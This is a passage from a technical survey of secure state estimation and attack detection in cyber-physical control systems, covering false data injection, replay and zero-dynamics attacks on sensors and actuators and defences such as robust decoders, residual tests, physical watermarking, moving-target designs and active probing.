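On some plants, the convex decoder corrects as many attacks as any decoder could. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of a plant whose state values move one place round a ring at each step, with one sensor at each place. The convex decoder does this well here because every sensor has measured every value after a full turn, so all the sensors respond equally strongly to any difference between two states.

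Fawzi and colleagues simulated the method on a random system with 25 state values and 20 sensors, with 200 runs for each number of spoofed sensors. The false amounts were 20 times as large as the state. The decoder they tested recovered the state in every run with five or fewer spoofed sensors, using fewer than 15 readings from each sensor. The exact decoder could handle nine spoofed sensors on almost any system of that size.

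They also tested the decoder on the 35-sensor power grid mentioned earlier, a standard 14-bus model with five generators and ten state values. It succeeded in every run with up to four spoofed sensors and in more than 90 per cent of runs with up to 12, in fewer than ten time steps. The decoder did not use the fact that the attacker could not spoof the one indispensable sensor.

In the simulations, the spoofed sensors were picked at random, so these figures measure how well the method handles random corruption. A deliberate attack is harder to handle, because an attacker who knew the model could look for the combinations of sensors that make the decoder fail.

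To handle attacks on actuators, Fawzi and colleagues add a second sum for false inputs, multiplied by a weight. On the power grid, the number of attacked generators hardly affected the results. On a random system, the decoder tolerated fewer spoofed sensors as the number of attacked actuators rose. They had no systematic way to choose the weight, and used 10 for the random system and 0.001 for the grid.

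### Updating the estimate as readings arrive

The convex decoder solves a new optimisation problem for each batch of readings, which may be too slow for a small onboard computer. Shoukry and Tabuada designed a lighter method that keeps a running guess of both the state and the false amounts. It repeats three steps:

1. Adjust both guesses slightly in the direction that most reduces the squared mismatch with the readings.
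2. Keep the guessed false amounts for the s sensors where they are largest, and set the rest to zero.
3. If the mismatch is no smaller than it was after the last accepted zeroing, cancel the new zeroing and go back to step 1.

The method is called event-triggered because the check in step 3, rather than a fixed schedule, determines how many adjustments the program makes. In the observer version, the program also uses the plant model to move its guesses forward in time whenever a new reading arrives.

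Their proof that the guesses converge needs much more than 2s-sparse observability. A change in the state and false amounts on up to 2s sensors, together scaled to length one, have a combined effect on the readings, measured by its squared size. The smallest such effect must be more than four-ninths of the largest effect possible when any number of sensors can have false amounts. For recovery to be possible in principle, the smallest effect only has to be above zero.

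The cart fails this test. With two readings per sensor, in metres and seconds, the largest effect is about 10.5, so the smallest effect would have to exceed 4.7. The smallest effect is at most 1, because adding a false amount of 1 to a single reading changes only that reading, by 1. Changing the units doesn't help. The method may still work on the cart, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Shoukry and Tabuada compared batch and observer versions of the method with the convex decoder in simulations of 100 random systems with 20 state values and 25 sensors, of which up to 12 were spoofed. Both versions ran about ten times faster than the decoder. The observer version needed less computation per reading than the batch version but took longer to reach an accurate estimate.

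They also simulated a ground robot driving round a five-metre square while an attacker alternated between spoofing its two wheel encoders. The attacker used random noise, then a jump followed by a steady drift, and finally a replay of old readings. The robot completed the square each time. Switching between encoders broke the assumption that the set of spoofed sensors stays fixed, but each stage lasted long enough for the estimate to settle.

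A newer group of methods, which Ballotta and colleagues call online sparse observers, uses only the latest reading at each step. Most are designed for false amounts that stay constant. The observer predicts the latest reading from its current guesses and corrects them according to the error. It then moves each guessed false amount towards zero by a fixed step, and sets any smaller than that step to zero. This removes small false amounts wrongly attributed to sensors that aren't under attack, but it also makes the observer underestimate real attacks. A variant based on Bregman distances, which measure the gap between guesses differently, avoids that bias.

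These observers have weaker guarantees than the batch methods. Ballotta and colleagues report that two earlier designs, including Shoukry and Tabuada's, perform poorly when they can use only the latest reading. Researchers have proved that the Bregman variant converges only for plants that repeat their motion periodically. There is still no full analysis with noise and no extension to nonlinear plants. If the false amounts can change arbitrarily, the attack is much harder to resist without using several readings together.

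### What noise changes

With noisy sensors, even unspoofed readings don't fit any state exactly, so the estimator must allow some mismatch. It can minimise the squared mismatch plus a penalty on the size of the estimated falsifications. A larger penalty makes it treat more small falsifications as noise.

Mishra and colleagues obtain a precise guarantee for Gaussian noise by applying the consistency check from their three-sensor example to every set of p − s sensors and accepting a set that passes. Let P_S be the mean squared error of a Kalman filter that uses a set S of honest sensors. Over a long enough window of N readings, their estimate satisfies, with probability as close to one as desired,

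(1/N) Σ ‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖² ≤ max P_S + ε

where the maximum is over all sets S of p − s sensors, and ε can be as small as the designer likes. Smaller values need longer windows.

No estimator can guarantee an error more than ε lower. The attacker can make s sensors report only zeros, leaving p − s useful ones. Even an estimator that knew which sensors were false could then do no better than a Kalman filter on the rest, and the attacker can choose to attack the most informative sensors.

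This protection can add little error. For example, suppose three sensors measure one randomly drifting number, and the drift at each step and the noise in each sensor have variance 1. A Kalman filter using all three honest sensors predicts the next value with a mean squared error of 1.26. If one sensor may be spoofed, the guaranteed error is 1.37, the same as with two honest sensors.

A spoofed sensor may remain in an accepted set if the errors it adds are small enough to pass the test. Mishra and colleagues therefore aim to detect only what they call effective attacks, which raise the average squared error more than ε above its normal level. The estimate stays accurate on average, but the estimator may never detect the tampering.

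A brief, large error can also have little effect on an average. Over 10,000 readings, a single error of ten metres adds only 0.01 square metres to the mean squared error. A brief error may not matter for a monthly energy estimate, but it could for a vehicle approaching a wall.

### Using the estimate for control

Once the decoder recovers the state, an ordinary feedback controller can use it to compute commands as if nobody had attacked the sensors. Fawzi and colleagues show that engineers can design the decoder and the controller separately without reducing the number of attacks the system tolerates.

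This works because the controller's commands don't affect whether the state is recoverable. Two cases with identical readings get identical commands. Those commands change the later readings by the same amount in both cases, so they neither help tell the two apart nor make other cases harder to tell apart. Conversely, as noted earlier, if a controller can steer the plant quickly enough despite s spoofed sensors, the state must be recoverable.

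The result covers only attacks on sensors. If the attacker also controls the actuators, it may be impossible to stabilise the plant, even with a perfect estimate of its state. The decoder must finish before the next command is due, and Shoukry and Tabuada point out that its running time limits how often the controller can sample the plant.

### When several states remain plausible

If the attacker can spoof more sensors than the plant tolerates, several states may fit the readings. The estimator can still keep all of them and choose a command that is safe for every one.

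In the earlier example of the cart with two spoofed position sensors, the only plausible starting positions are 4.0 and 7.0 metres. If the track ends at 12 metres, the controller can keep the cart from hitting the end by braking as if it had started at 7.0 metres. If it started at 4.0 metres, it will stop three metres earlier than necessary. The controller may not be able to protect the cart if there are limits on both sides. The two possible positions stay three metres apart whatever the motor does, so no command can keep both inside a two-metre zone.

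In general, the estimator looks for a state that fits the readings from each set of p − s sensors, and keeps every state it finds. If the plant stays observable after losing any s sensors, each set gives at most one state, so the list is finite, although it can be long when there are many sensors. The controller then needs a single sequence of commands that keeps the plant safe whichever state on the list is the true one. A separate safe sequence for each state isn't enough, because braking might save the cart in one case and leave it in danger in another.

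If three of the cart's sensors may be spoofed, even this list can become infinite, because an attacker can add the same offset to all three position sensors without being detected, and the cart could be anywhere on the track. The speed is still certain, because the attacker would have to spoof all five sensors to fake it. The controller can therefore stop the cart, but it needs another source of information to determine whether there is enough track left to do so.

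## When does a physical model reveal an attack, and when is the attack invisible?

Many control systems run an ordinary observer and raise an alarm when the readings stray too far from its predictions, without ever trying to reconstruct the true state from falsified readings. Detecting attacks this way takes far less computation than searching for the spoofed sensors, but an attacker who knows the plant model can sometimes falsify the readings without setting off the alarm.

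### From residual to alarm

The alarm depends on the observer's residual, r(t) = y(t) − Cx̂(t). Even without an attack it isn't zero, because sensors are noisy and small disturbances push the plant about. Engineers therefore have to decide how large a residual should count as suspicious. The chi-squared test combines the residuals of all p sensors into one number:

g(t) = r(t)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ r(t)

Here Σ is the covariance of the residuals without an attack, and multiplying by its inverse puts precise and imprecise sensors on the same scale. With Gaussian noise, g(t) follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, so an engineer can look up the threshold τ that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms.

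Suppose the cart has one position sensor, read once a second, and its residuals have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres when there is no attack. An attacker shifts one residual by 0.3 metres.

| Alarm if the residual exceeds | Threshold τ | False alarms | Chance of missing the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 4 | 164 an hour | 16% |
| 0.3 m | 9 | 10 an hour | 50% |
| 0.4 m | 16 | 1 every 4.4 hours | 84% |

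Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer and missed attacks more common. A test that uses several readings can improve on both. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps two running totals, one for upward drift and one for downward:

S⁺(t+1) = max(0, S⁺(t) + r(t) − b)

S⁻(t+1) = max(0, S⁻(t) − r(t) − b)

The allowance b stops ordinary noise from building up, and the alarm sounds when either total passes a threshold. With b at 0.05 metres and the threshold at 0.5, the cart's test gives a false alarm about once in 465 readings. If an attack shifts every residual by 0.1 metres, the test detects it after about ten readings. A chi-squared test with τ = 9 has a similar false alarm rate, one in 370 readings, but takes 44 readings on average to detect the same attack.

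All these tests use only the residual, so if an attack leaves the residual exactly as it would have been otherwise, no choice of test or threshold can detect it.

### Falsifications that fit a static model

Power grids provided the best-known example. A control centre estimates the voltage angles across the grid from meters that measure power flows, and it traditionally checks each batch of readings separately. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, used the standard linear approximation, in which honest readings are y = Hx plus noise. H is the grid's measurement matrix, the counterpart of C. The control centre computes the weighted least-squares estimate

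x̂ = Ky, where K = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW

and W gives more weight to more precise meters. It then raises an alarm if the length of the residual, ‖y − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold.

Now suppose the attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any list of changes to the state. Since KH is the identity matrix, the new estimate is

K(y + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(y + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = y − Hx̂

The estimate is wrong by c, but the residual hasn't changed, so the alarm is exactly as likely to sound as it was without the attack. A falsification of any other form changes the residual, though perhaps by too little to notice.

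A grid with two unknown angles and three meters shows why this works. The first two meters measure one angle each, and the third measures the first angle minus the second. If the angles are 5 and 2, the correct readings are 5, 2 and 3. If an attacker changes only the first reading to 6, the readings contradict each other, because 6 − 2 isn't 3. If the attacker also changes the third reading to 4, the readings match those of an ordinary grid whose first angle is 6.

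The attacker has to falsify every meter whose entry in Hc is nonzero. In a large grid this can be a small share of the total, because each meter responds to only a few nearby angles. In simulations of a standard 300-bus grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that ten meters were enough in most cases to insert a chosen error into one angle. (A bus is a junction where lines, generators or consumers connect.)

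Liu and colleagues note practical limits on these attacks. The attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns, and must be able to alter meters, many of which are in protected substations, or their data. Experienced operators might also notice anomalies that the residual test missed. Real power flows are nonlinear, so attacks designed for the linear model may have less effect on large grids.

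A test that checks each batch of readings separately also can't detect any attack on the plant itself, such as someone pushing the cart or drawing water from a tank. The sensors report the altered state correctly, so their readings agree with one another at every moment.

### What the dynamics add

*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) calls a monitor static if it ignores how readings taken at different times relate to each other, and dynamic if it uses the plant's dynamics and the whole record of readings.

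Suppose a cart has one position sensor and one speedometer. Every pair of readings fits some state, so a static monitor can never raise an alarm. The cart is rolling at 0.5 metres per second, and an attacker makes the position sensor report 4.0, 4.6 and 5.2 metres in successive seconds. A dynamic monitor detects the attack because the reported position is rising by 0.6 metres per second while the speedometer reads 0.5.

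To find what even a dynamic monitor misses, let a(t) list the attacker's signals and subtract the effect of the known inputs:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Fa(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + Ga(t)

F describes how the signals act on the plant, and G describes how they alter the readings, so Ga(t) is the attack vector e(t). An undetectable attack produces readings that the plant could also produce without an attack. Because the model is linear, subtracting the unattacked plant's motion from the attacked plant's gives another possible motion of the attacked plant, with all readings equal to zero.

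The zero dynamics are the motions, driven by the attacker's signals, that keep every reading at zero. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that an attack is undetectable by any dynamic monitor exactly when it excites only the zero dynamics. Such attacks exist if and only if the system has an invariant zero, which is a number λ for which some nonzero state z and some list g satisfy

(λI − A)z = Fg and Cz + Gg = 0

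The attacker can then use the signal λᵗg. It moves the state by λᵗz while the two effects on the readings, one through the plant and one through the sensors, cancel at every step. (If λ is a complex number, the hidden motion oscillates.)

If the attacker can alter only sensors, F is zero and the first equation becomes Az = λz, so z must be an eigenvector of A. The second equation then requires the attacker to control every sensor that responds to z. This is why the eigenvector count described earlier gives the size of the smallest undetectable attack.

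An attack on the motor alone can also be undetectable. This can happen with the rocking cart described earlier, whose motor alternately pushes it backwards and forwards between readings, if all its sensors measure position. Its invariant zero is −1 because the hidden speed reverses at every step but stays the same size. If a system's zero has a magnitude larger than 1, the hidden motion grows at every step until it damages the plant or carries it outside the range where the linear model holds. If the magnitude is smaller than 1, the hidden motion dies away.

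A monitor that uses the system's dynamics can be much harder to deceive. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2011) compared static and dynamic monitors on a standard 14-bus grid. An attacker can deceive the static monitor by falsifying four measurements. But if one angle measurement is known to be correct, the dynamic monitor detects every attack on the remaining measurements, no matter how many the attacker falsifies. The history of that one angle determines the state of the whole grid, so the monitor can calculate what every other meter should report. This result assumes exact readings and a correct model. With real noise, a single angle may provide little information about distant parts of the grid.

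In a second example, Pasqualetti and colleagues simulated an attack on the grid itself. The grid had three generators and six buses, and its only sensors measured the first generator's rotor angle and speed. An attacker could vary the power drawn at two buses to make the other two generators unstable without changing the sensor readings. The layout allows this because the effects of both attack signals must pass through the same point before they reach the sensors, so one signal can cancel the other there. More generally, almost every grid with a given layout has no undetectable attacks if the monitor has the starting state and each attack signal has its own separate path to a sensor.

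Moving one sensor to another bus gave the grid two such paths. Four invariant zeros remained, which an attacker could use to stay undetected if the monitor didn't know the state when the attack began. But all four had negative real parts, so in the continuous-time model used there, the hidden motions died away and an undetectable attack could no longer be sustained.

*Robust Structural Analysis and Design of Distributed Control Systems*, by Weerakkody, Liu and Sinopoli, applies this kind of analysis at the design stage. It gives operators tools for laying out a distributed control system so that no zero-dynamics attack exists, even if the attacker controls up to a chosen number of controllers and sensors.

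If a system has no undetectable attacks, an observer that starts from the system's true state can detect every attack. Pasqualetti and colleagues construct such an observer in the second part of their 2012 work, and its residual stays at zero if and only if there is no attack. If the observer starts from a guess instead, its initial error takes time to fade, and it may miss an attack that fades at least as quickly.

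### Hiding in the noise

Noise doesn't expose undetectable attacks, and it makes other attacks easier to hide because the monitor has to tolerate small residuals. A stealthy attack keeps the residual below the alarm threshold, although a perfect monitor might notice it. *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* (2016) describes an attacker who aims to make the estimation error grow without limit while barely changing the residual.

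Whether this is possible depends mainly on the plant. Let δ(t) = x(t) − x̂(t) be the estimation error and w(t) the disturbance. From the equations for the plant and the observer,

δ(t+1) = Aδ(t) + w(t) − Lr(t)

Normally the residual contains Cδ(t), so a large error produces a large residual, and the last term pulls the estimate back towards the true state. An attacker who controls all the sensors can choose the residual. The estimate then receives no correction from the real plant, and only the alarm threshold limits the attacker.

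Suppose a plant's state is a single number that the dynamics multiply by λ at each step. The gain L is 0.5, the alarm sounds when the residual exceeds 0.3, and there are no disturbances. The attacker does best by holding the residual just below 0.3, which adds almost 0.15 to the error at every step.

| Multiplier λ | Largest error after 50 readings | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
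| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 7.5 | None |
| 1.1 | 175 | None |

When λ is below 1, old errors fade and the total settles at 0.15/(1 − λ). When λ is exactly 1, they add up, and when it is above 1, the plant amplifies them. For a balancing robot, λ is above 1. Once the controller's estimate of the robot's lean is slightly wrong, the real lean grows by itself, and the attacker only has to keep subtracting that growth from the readings.

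Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, worked out when an attacker with only some of the sensors can do this to a plant with a Kalman filter and a standard optimal controller. The error can grow without limit while the residual stays small if and only if A has an unstable eigenvalue with an eigenvector v that meets two requirements:

- The attacker controls every sensor that responds to v, which means that Cv is zero at all the other sensors.
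- The attacker can push the estimation error into the direction of v using only small residuals.

The first requirement is the same as for an undetectable sensor attack. A monitor that already has a good estimate would detect a sudden large shift, even along v, because the readings would jump. Because the plant is unstable, the attacker can instead start with a shift small enough to pass for noise and let the plant enlarge it.

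The cart counts as unstable here because it has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. If an attacker controls all three position sensors and makes the reported position drift by one centimetre per second, the readings from the two uncompromised speedometers will differ from the speed implied by the position sensors by one centimetre per second, which may be well within their noise. After an hour, the estimated position is off by 36 metres. The attack is stealthy but not undetectable, since a monitor that averaged the speed readings over the hour could find the discrepancy if the speedometers were themselves unbiased.

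The condition also depends on the estimator. According to *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (2020), some estimators other than the Kalman filter are vulnerable to such attacks even when the plant isn't unstable.

Nonlinear plants have a similar weakness. Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, use a stricter definition of stealth, under which no detector can do better than guessing. They show that an attacker with complete knowledge of the system can cause large damage if the plant alone is unstable, meaning that nearby motions drift apart, and the plant with its controller is stable, meaning that nearby motions converge quickly. A well-controlled unstable plant therefore meets both conditions.

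### Damage on stable plants

A stable plant limits the estimation error under attack, but the limit may be too high to be useful. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls every sensor and wants only to avoid the alarm. In the paper's example, a stable plant with two state values, the estimation error can't exceed 1.22 in normal operation. With the alarm threshold at 1.72, just high enough to rule out false alarms, the limit under attack is 19.37.

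The difference matters because safety systems often rely on the normal bound. Stafström and colleagues simulated a safety filter, a program that overrides any command that would take the plant out of a safe region. It was meant to keep the sum of the two state values at or below zero, with a margin that allowed for an error of 1.22. The attack shifted the estimate further into the safe region, so the filter stopped intervening and the true sum rose to six. With a margin of 19.37 the plant stayed safe, but a margin that large can make the controller much too cautious for normal work.

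Lowering the alarm threshold proportionally reduces only the part of the damage that comes from the residual. In the example, that part is about 14.4 of the 19.37. The other 5.0 comes from ordinary disturbances, which the observer no longer corrects because it isn't receiving genuine readings. So even a threshold near zero would leave the bound under attack about four times the normal one. Lower thresholds also cause more false alarms, although in tests on 1,000 random systems Stafström and colleagues could often cut the threshold by a quarter without adding many.

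An engineer can also reduce the observer's gain L, so that the estimate depends less on the sensors. A gain of zero removes the attacker's influence on the estimate, but it also prevents genuine readings from correcting it. Stafström and colleagues use optimisation to choose a compromise. Their observers had lower error bounds than a Kalman filter under attack, but usually higher ones in normal operation.

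The bounds are much better when some sensors are honest. If the plant stays observable after losing any s sensors, every eigenvector affects more than s of them, so an attacker with s sensors can't meet Mo and Sinopoli's first requirement. Lee and colleagues give a bound for this case that doesn't depend on whether the plant is stable. Suppose the noise in each sensor's record is never larger than v. The monitor computes a least-squares estimate from all p records and raises an alarm if any sensor's residual exceeds √p · v. If no alarm sounds, the error of the estimate is at most

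(√p + 1) √(p − s) · v / ρ

where ρ measures how strongly the least informative group of p − s sensors responds to changes in the state. For three sensors that measure one fixed position with at most 0.1 metres of noise, the alarm level is 0.17 metres. An attacker with one sensor who doesn't trigger it can't make the estimate wrong by more than 0.27 metres. This limits the harm without identifying the false sensor. As with recovery, the guarantee becomes weak when ρ is small.

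### Putting a number on security

Since almost every plant allows some stealthy attack, asking whether one exists isn't a good way to compare designs. Researchers instead ask how much harm the worst one can do. The 2025 review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* organises much of this work around one optimisation problem:

maximise J(a) subject to f(r) ≤ τ

J is the harm from attack a, such as the estimation error or the distance from a target. The function f is whatever detection test the operator uses, so the constraint allows only attacks that raise no alarm. The review calls the answer an impact metric.

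Teixeira and colleagues solved an early version of this problem for attacks that add a constant bias. Once the plant has settled, the bias shifts the state and the residual, and each shift is a matrix times the bias. The worst bias has the largest ratio of state shift to residual shift. Finding it is a generalised eigenvalue problem, which standard software can solve.

A more general metric, the output-to-output gain, allows the attack to vary over time. It is the largest possible value of

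‖y_p‖² / ‖r‖²

where y_p lists the quantities the operator cares about, and each norm adds up the squares over the whole course of the attack. A gain of 100 means that an attacker who keeps the residual's total below 1 can do at most 100 units of harm. The quantities in y_p needn't be ones that any sensor measures. The review gives the example of seven connected water tanks, in which the operator measures the first tank but wants a steady level in the sixth. An attack on the pump signals badly disturbs the sixth tank while the readings from the first stay below the alarm level.

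For a system with unstable invariant zeros, this gain is infinite because the harm can grow while the residual stays at zero. An infinite value indicates a serious weakness, but it doesn't help an engineer choose between two controllers that both have it. The review describes two modified versions that are finite more often. One limits the attack's total energy, which gives a finite answer whenever the plant and controller are stable together. The other requires the plant to return to rest after the attack, so an attacker can't let a hidden motion grow forever, and only zeros of magnitude exactly 1 can make the answer infinite. These metrics also leave out noise, since noise alone would make the totals infinite over an unlimited time.

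Researchers also measure how many components an attacker must control to stay undetected, and the review treats a low number as a sign that an attack is more likely. On the 14-bus grid with six measured angles, an attacker who has taken over the second generator needs two more actuators to leave no trace in the readings, while one who has taken over the fifth needs six more. By this measure, the second generator should be protected first. The number is hard to compute for large systems, and it can change sharply when part of a grid disconnects, so a ranking made for one configuration may not hold for another.

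The results of both approaches depend on which signals the monitor checks. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*, argue that an input residual is better for finding attacks than the usual residual, which compares sensor readings with predictions. The input residual is the difference between the actual command and the one the control law would give for the estimated state. In their analysis, attacks and ordinary faults affect different parts of the combined record of commands and readings, so a monitor that uses both residuals can distinguish attacks from faults. They also propose an "attack stability margin" to measure how vulnerable a control loop is.

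Most of these metrics assume that the attacker knows the plant, the controller, the detection test and its threshold, so they overstate the danger from an attacker who knows less. The 2025 review therefore recommends risk metrics that treat the attacker's knowledge of the plant as uncertain and assign probabilities to the possible damage.

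## What do secret probing signals and protected sensors add?

An attacker who knows the plant, the controller and the alarm threshold can work out in advance which false readings the monitor will accept. Defenders can prevent this with something the attacker lacks, such as a secret signal added to the commands or a sensor that nobody else can alter.

### Replayed readings

Stuxnet hid its sabotage with a replay attack, in which the attacker damages the plant while sending the controller a recording of normal readings in place of the live ones.

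A residual test can miss a replay because the recorded readings are genuine. Suppose the controller computes its command from the estimated state, u(t) = −Kx̂(t), where K is the controller's gain. The observer then follows

x̂(t+1) = (A − BK − LC)x̂(t) + Ly(t)

When the attacker made the recording, the observer computed its estimates from the same readings with the same equation. Each step therefore multiplies the gap between the new estimates and the old ones by A − BK − LC. If this matrix is stable, the gap fades and the residuals approach the recorded ones, which looked normal. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) concludes that the chi-squared test is then useless against replays. If the matrix is unstable, the gap grows and the test detects any long replay. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues add in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent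 Attacks in Control Systems* that a replay is also stealthy when the controller computes each command directly from the latest readings.

### A secret signal in the command

In 2009 Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal, now called a physical watermark, to the controller's commands. If an attacker replays recorded sensor readings, they show the effect of an old watermark instead of the current one. Weerakkody and colleagues compare the watermark to a nonce, the random number that one computer sends another to check that the reply is fresh.

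Take a heated tank whose temperature is x(t) degrees from its target:

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The random disturbance w(t) has variance 1, the thermometer is exact, and the controller uses u(t) = −0.4y(t). The monitor subtracts the model's prediction, 0.4y(t), from each new reading y(t+1). Without an attack, the difference is w(t). During a replay, it is an old disturbance with the same variance, so the monitor can't detect the replay, except perhaps from a jump when the recording starts.

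If the controller adds a watermark m(t) with variance 0.25 to each command, the unexplained change in a live reading becomes m(t) + w(t). The monitor multiplies this change by m(t) and averages the products. The average tends to 0.25 for live readings and to zero for a replay, whose old watermark is unrelated to the new one. If the monitor averages 100 readings and raises an alarm below 0.125, it gives a false alarm about 2% of the time and misses a replay about 1% of the time.

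The watermark also disturbs the tank, raising the variance of the temperature by 25%, from 1.19 to 1.49. A watermark with variance 0.01 would raise it by only 1%, but the monitor would need about 1,700 readings to do roughly as well.

Simulations of larger plants show the same trade-off. In *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016), the statistical evidence of a replay faded to zero without a watermark. With a watermark that raised the control cost by 40%, the evidence never fell below a fixed level, which was proportional to the watermark's variance. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) reports that detection took much longer on a model of four connected tanks once the watermark became too weak. Somarakis, Goyal and colleagues (2024) try to lower the control cost by replacing the added noise with a randomly delayed copy of the state estimate. They tested this on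 a temperature-control example and describe it as promising, though harder to analyse.

Detection also depends on the choice of test. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017) compared a correlation test with the chi-squared test, and the correlation test did better in every case. It also did not raise an alarm during an ordinary sensor fault that triggered the chi-squared test, because the faulty sensor's readings still contained the watermark. An operator who runs both tests can therefore tell some faults from attacks.

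### Sensors that invent their readings

An attacker can forge readings more convincingly than by replaying a recording. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, assume that the attacker controls every sensor, sees the true readings and can report anything. Without a watermark, such an attacker can simulate the tank and report the simulated readings. The attacker knows the control law and the readings sent to the controller, so can calculate every command, and only has to add invented disturbances with the right variance. No test on the readings can expose the forgery.

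In their scheme the actuator adds the watermark, keeps its values private and runs two tests on the unexplained changes. The first subtracts the watermark and checks that the remaining variance equals that of the disturbance. The second leaves the watermark in and checks that the variance equals that of the disturbance and watermark together. On the heated tank, with a watermark variance of 0.25, four kinds of reading give these long-run results:

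| Readings sent to the controller | First test (should be 1.00) | Second test (should be 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| True readings | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| A simulated tank | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| A replay | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Each real unexplained change multiplied by −0.6 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The replay passes the second test, and the last forgery passes the first, so the monitor needs both.

Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that a forgery can pass both tests indefinitely only if its average power is zero. Let v(t) be the part the attacker adds to the true unexplained change. The attacker sees only the sum of the watermark and the disturbance and can't separate them, so any v correlated with the disturbance is also correlated with the watermark. To pass both tests, v must be uncorrelated with the watermark, and therefore with the disturbance. An uncorrelated v adds its own variance to the first test's result, so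 its average power (the average of v²) must be zero.

The guarantee covers v, so what it implies for the readings depends on the plant. If the dynamics multiply the state by a at each step, the false amount e(t) in the reading follows e(t+1) = ae(t) + v(t+1). On the heated tank, a is 0.8, so old false amounts fade and the reported temperature must be right on average. On an unstable plant, the growing false-data attack described earlier requires only a tiny v at the start and none afterwards. The watermark still appears correctly in the readings because the attacker only adds to them. This is why Weerakkody and colleagues find that watermarks fail against stealthy false-data and zero-dynamics attacks.

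The proof also concerns averages over unlimited time, and a short burst of false readings has no effect on such averages. Satchidanandan and Kumar therefore recommend testing a moving window of recent readings. They add that the test must never stop, because an attacker may behave honestly for a long time first. How strong the watermark must be depends on the noise. With Gaussian disturbances, it can be as weak as the operator likes if slower detection is acceptable. For other disturbances, their theorem requires a watermark as strong as the disturbance, and adding it multiplies the standard deviation of the noise by √2.

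### Keeping the watermark secret

All of this assumes that the attacker can't read the watermark. An attacker who knows the plant model and sees the full commands can simulate the correct response and forge readings that pass both tests. Weerakkody and colleagues recommend encrypting the commands and note that actuators usually have more computing power for this than sensors.

The attacker must also be unable to predict the watermark. Computers usually produce random numbers from a formula and a secret starting value, and a weak formula can defeat the scheme. Weerakkody and colleagues describe how an insider could predict the watermark when it comes from a linear congruential generator, which computes each number from the last by multiplying, adding and taking a remainder. The insider estimates past watermarks from old commands and readings, converts them back into the generator's raw output,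 and searches for the formula's constants, which may have as few as 2³² possible values. The insider can then predict every later watermark until the operator changes the constants.

### Changing the plant or the messages

A watermark can't expose an attacker who leaves it intact, so some defences hide part of the plant model instead. In Weerakkody and colleagues' moving-target design, engineers attach an extra device that responds to the plant's state, and a secret random sequence keeps changing how it responds. An attacker who pushes the plant off course can subtract the effect from the normal readings, but to stay hidden they must also subtract it from the device's readings, without knowing how much those readings have changed.

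Weerakkody and colleagues simulated this on the four tanks, with four extra state values and two extra sensors. The attacker added a constant voltage to the pump signals and tried to remove its effect from all the readings. With full knowledge of the changing coefficients, the attacker shifted the water levels substantially and left no trace in the readings. When the attacker had to guess the coefficients, the monitor easily detected an attack of only 0.2 volts, even with the false-alarm probability set at one in ten million. The simulated attacker didn't try to learn the coefficients from the device's own readings. The researchers expect that learning them would help little if they change at every step, but slower changes would leave more time to learn.

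A second version switches the plant itself between several modes of operation. This can let an operator identify more false sensors than the limit for a plant with fixed dynamics. The result assumes the attacker doesn't use past commands and readings, and unplanned switching is likely to make control worse.

Coding hides the format of the messages without changing the plant. Suppose the cart sends the sum and the difference of its position and speed, and the receiver recovers the two values by adding and subtracting the messages and halving the results. An attacker who thinks the first message is the position and adds 3 to it raises both the decoded position and the decoded speed by 1.5. The decoded speed then no longer matches how fast the position is changing. An attacker who knew the code would add 3 to both messages, which shifts the decoded position by three metres and doesn't change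 the speed. The sensor and receiver must therefore keep the code secret and change it before the attacker can work it out.

Huang, Polycarpou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Distributed Consensus Estimation under False Data Injection Attacks*, apply such codes to a network whose sensors exchange state estimates with their neighbours. They prove that comparing the estimates with one another stops most stealthy attacks, and they give a procedure for choosing which channels still need a code. Coding protects only the communication link, so it can't help if an attacker changes what a sensor measures, for example by heating a thermometer.

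### Probing for the false sensor

A watermark can show that some readings are false without showing which sensor to ignore. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) describes a program that chooses commands to help identify the attacked sensor. The program tracks the probability that each sensor is under attack and updates it whenever an anomaly detector raises an alert. If it is uncertain enough whether a sensor is under attack, the program computes two state estimates, one with that sensor and one without it. It then chooses the command for which the two estimates predict the most different readings, provided that the plant would stay safe in either case.

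Probing of this kind works only if the effect of a command depends on the state. On the cart, a push changes the speed by the same amount wherever the cart is, so probing cannot show whether the cart is at 4.0 metres or 7.0. Andersson and Dán use a cart with a pole balanced on top, where the effect of a push depends on the pole's angle.

They simulated attacks on its wheel encoder, camera and motion sensor, with 50 runs for each attack. In all but the shortest attack, every rival method let the pole fall in every run. Their method failed much less often, and probing helped most when the attacker falsified more than one sensor. In one test, attacks on the encoder and the motion sensor overlapped. After the encoder attack ended, the version with probing stopped treating the encoder as suspect sooner than the version without it.

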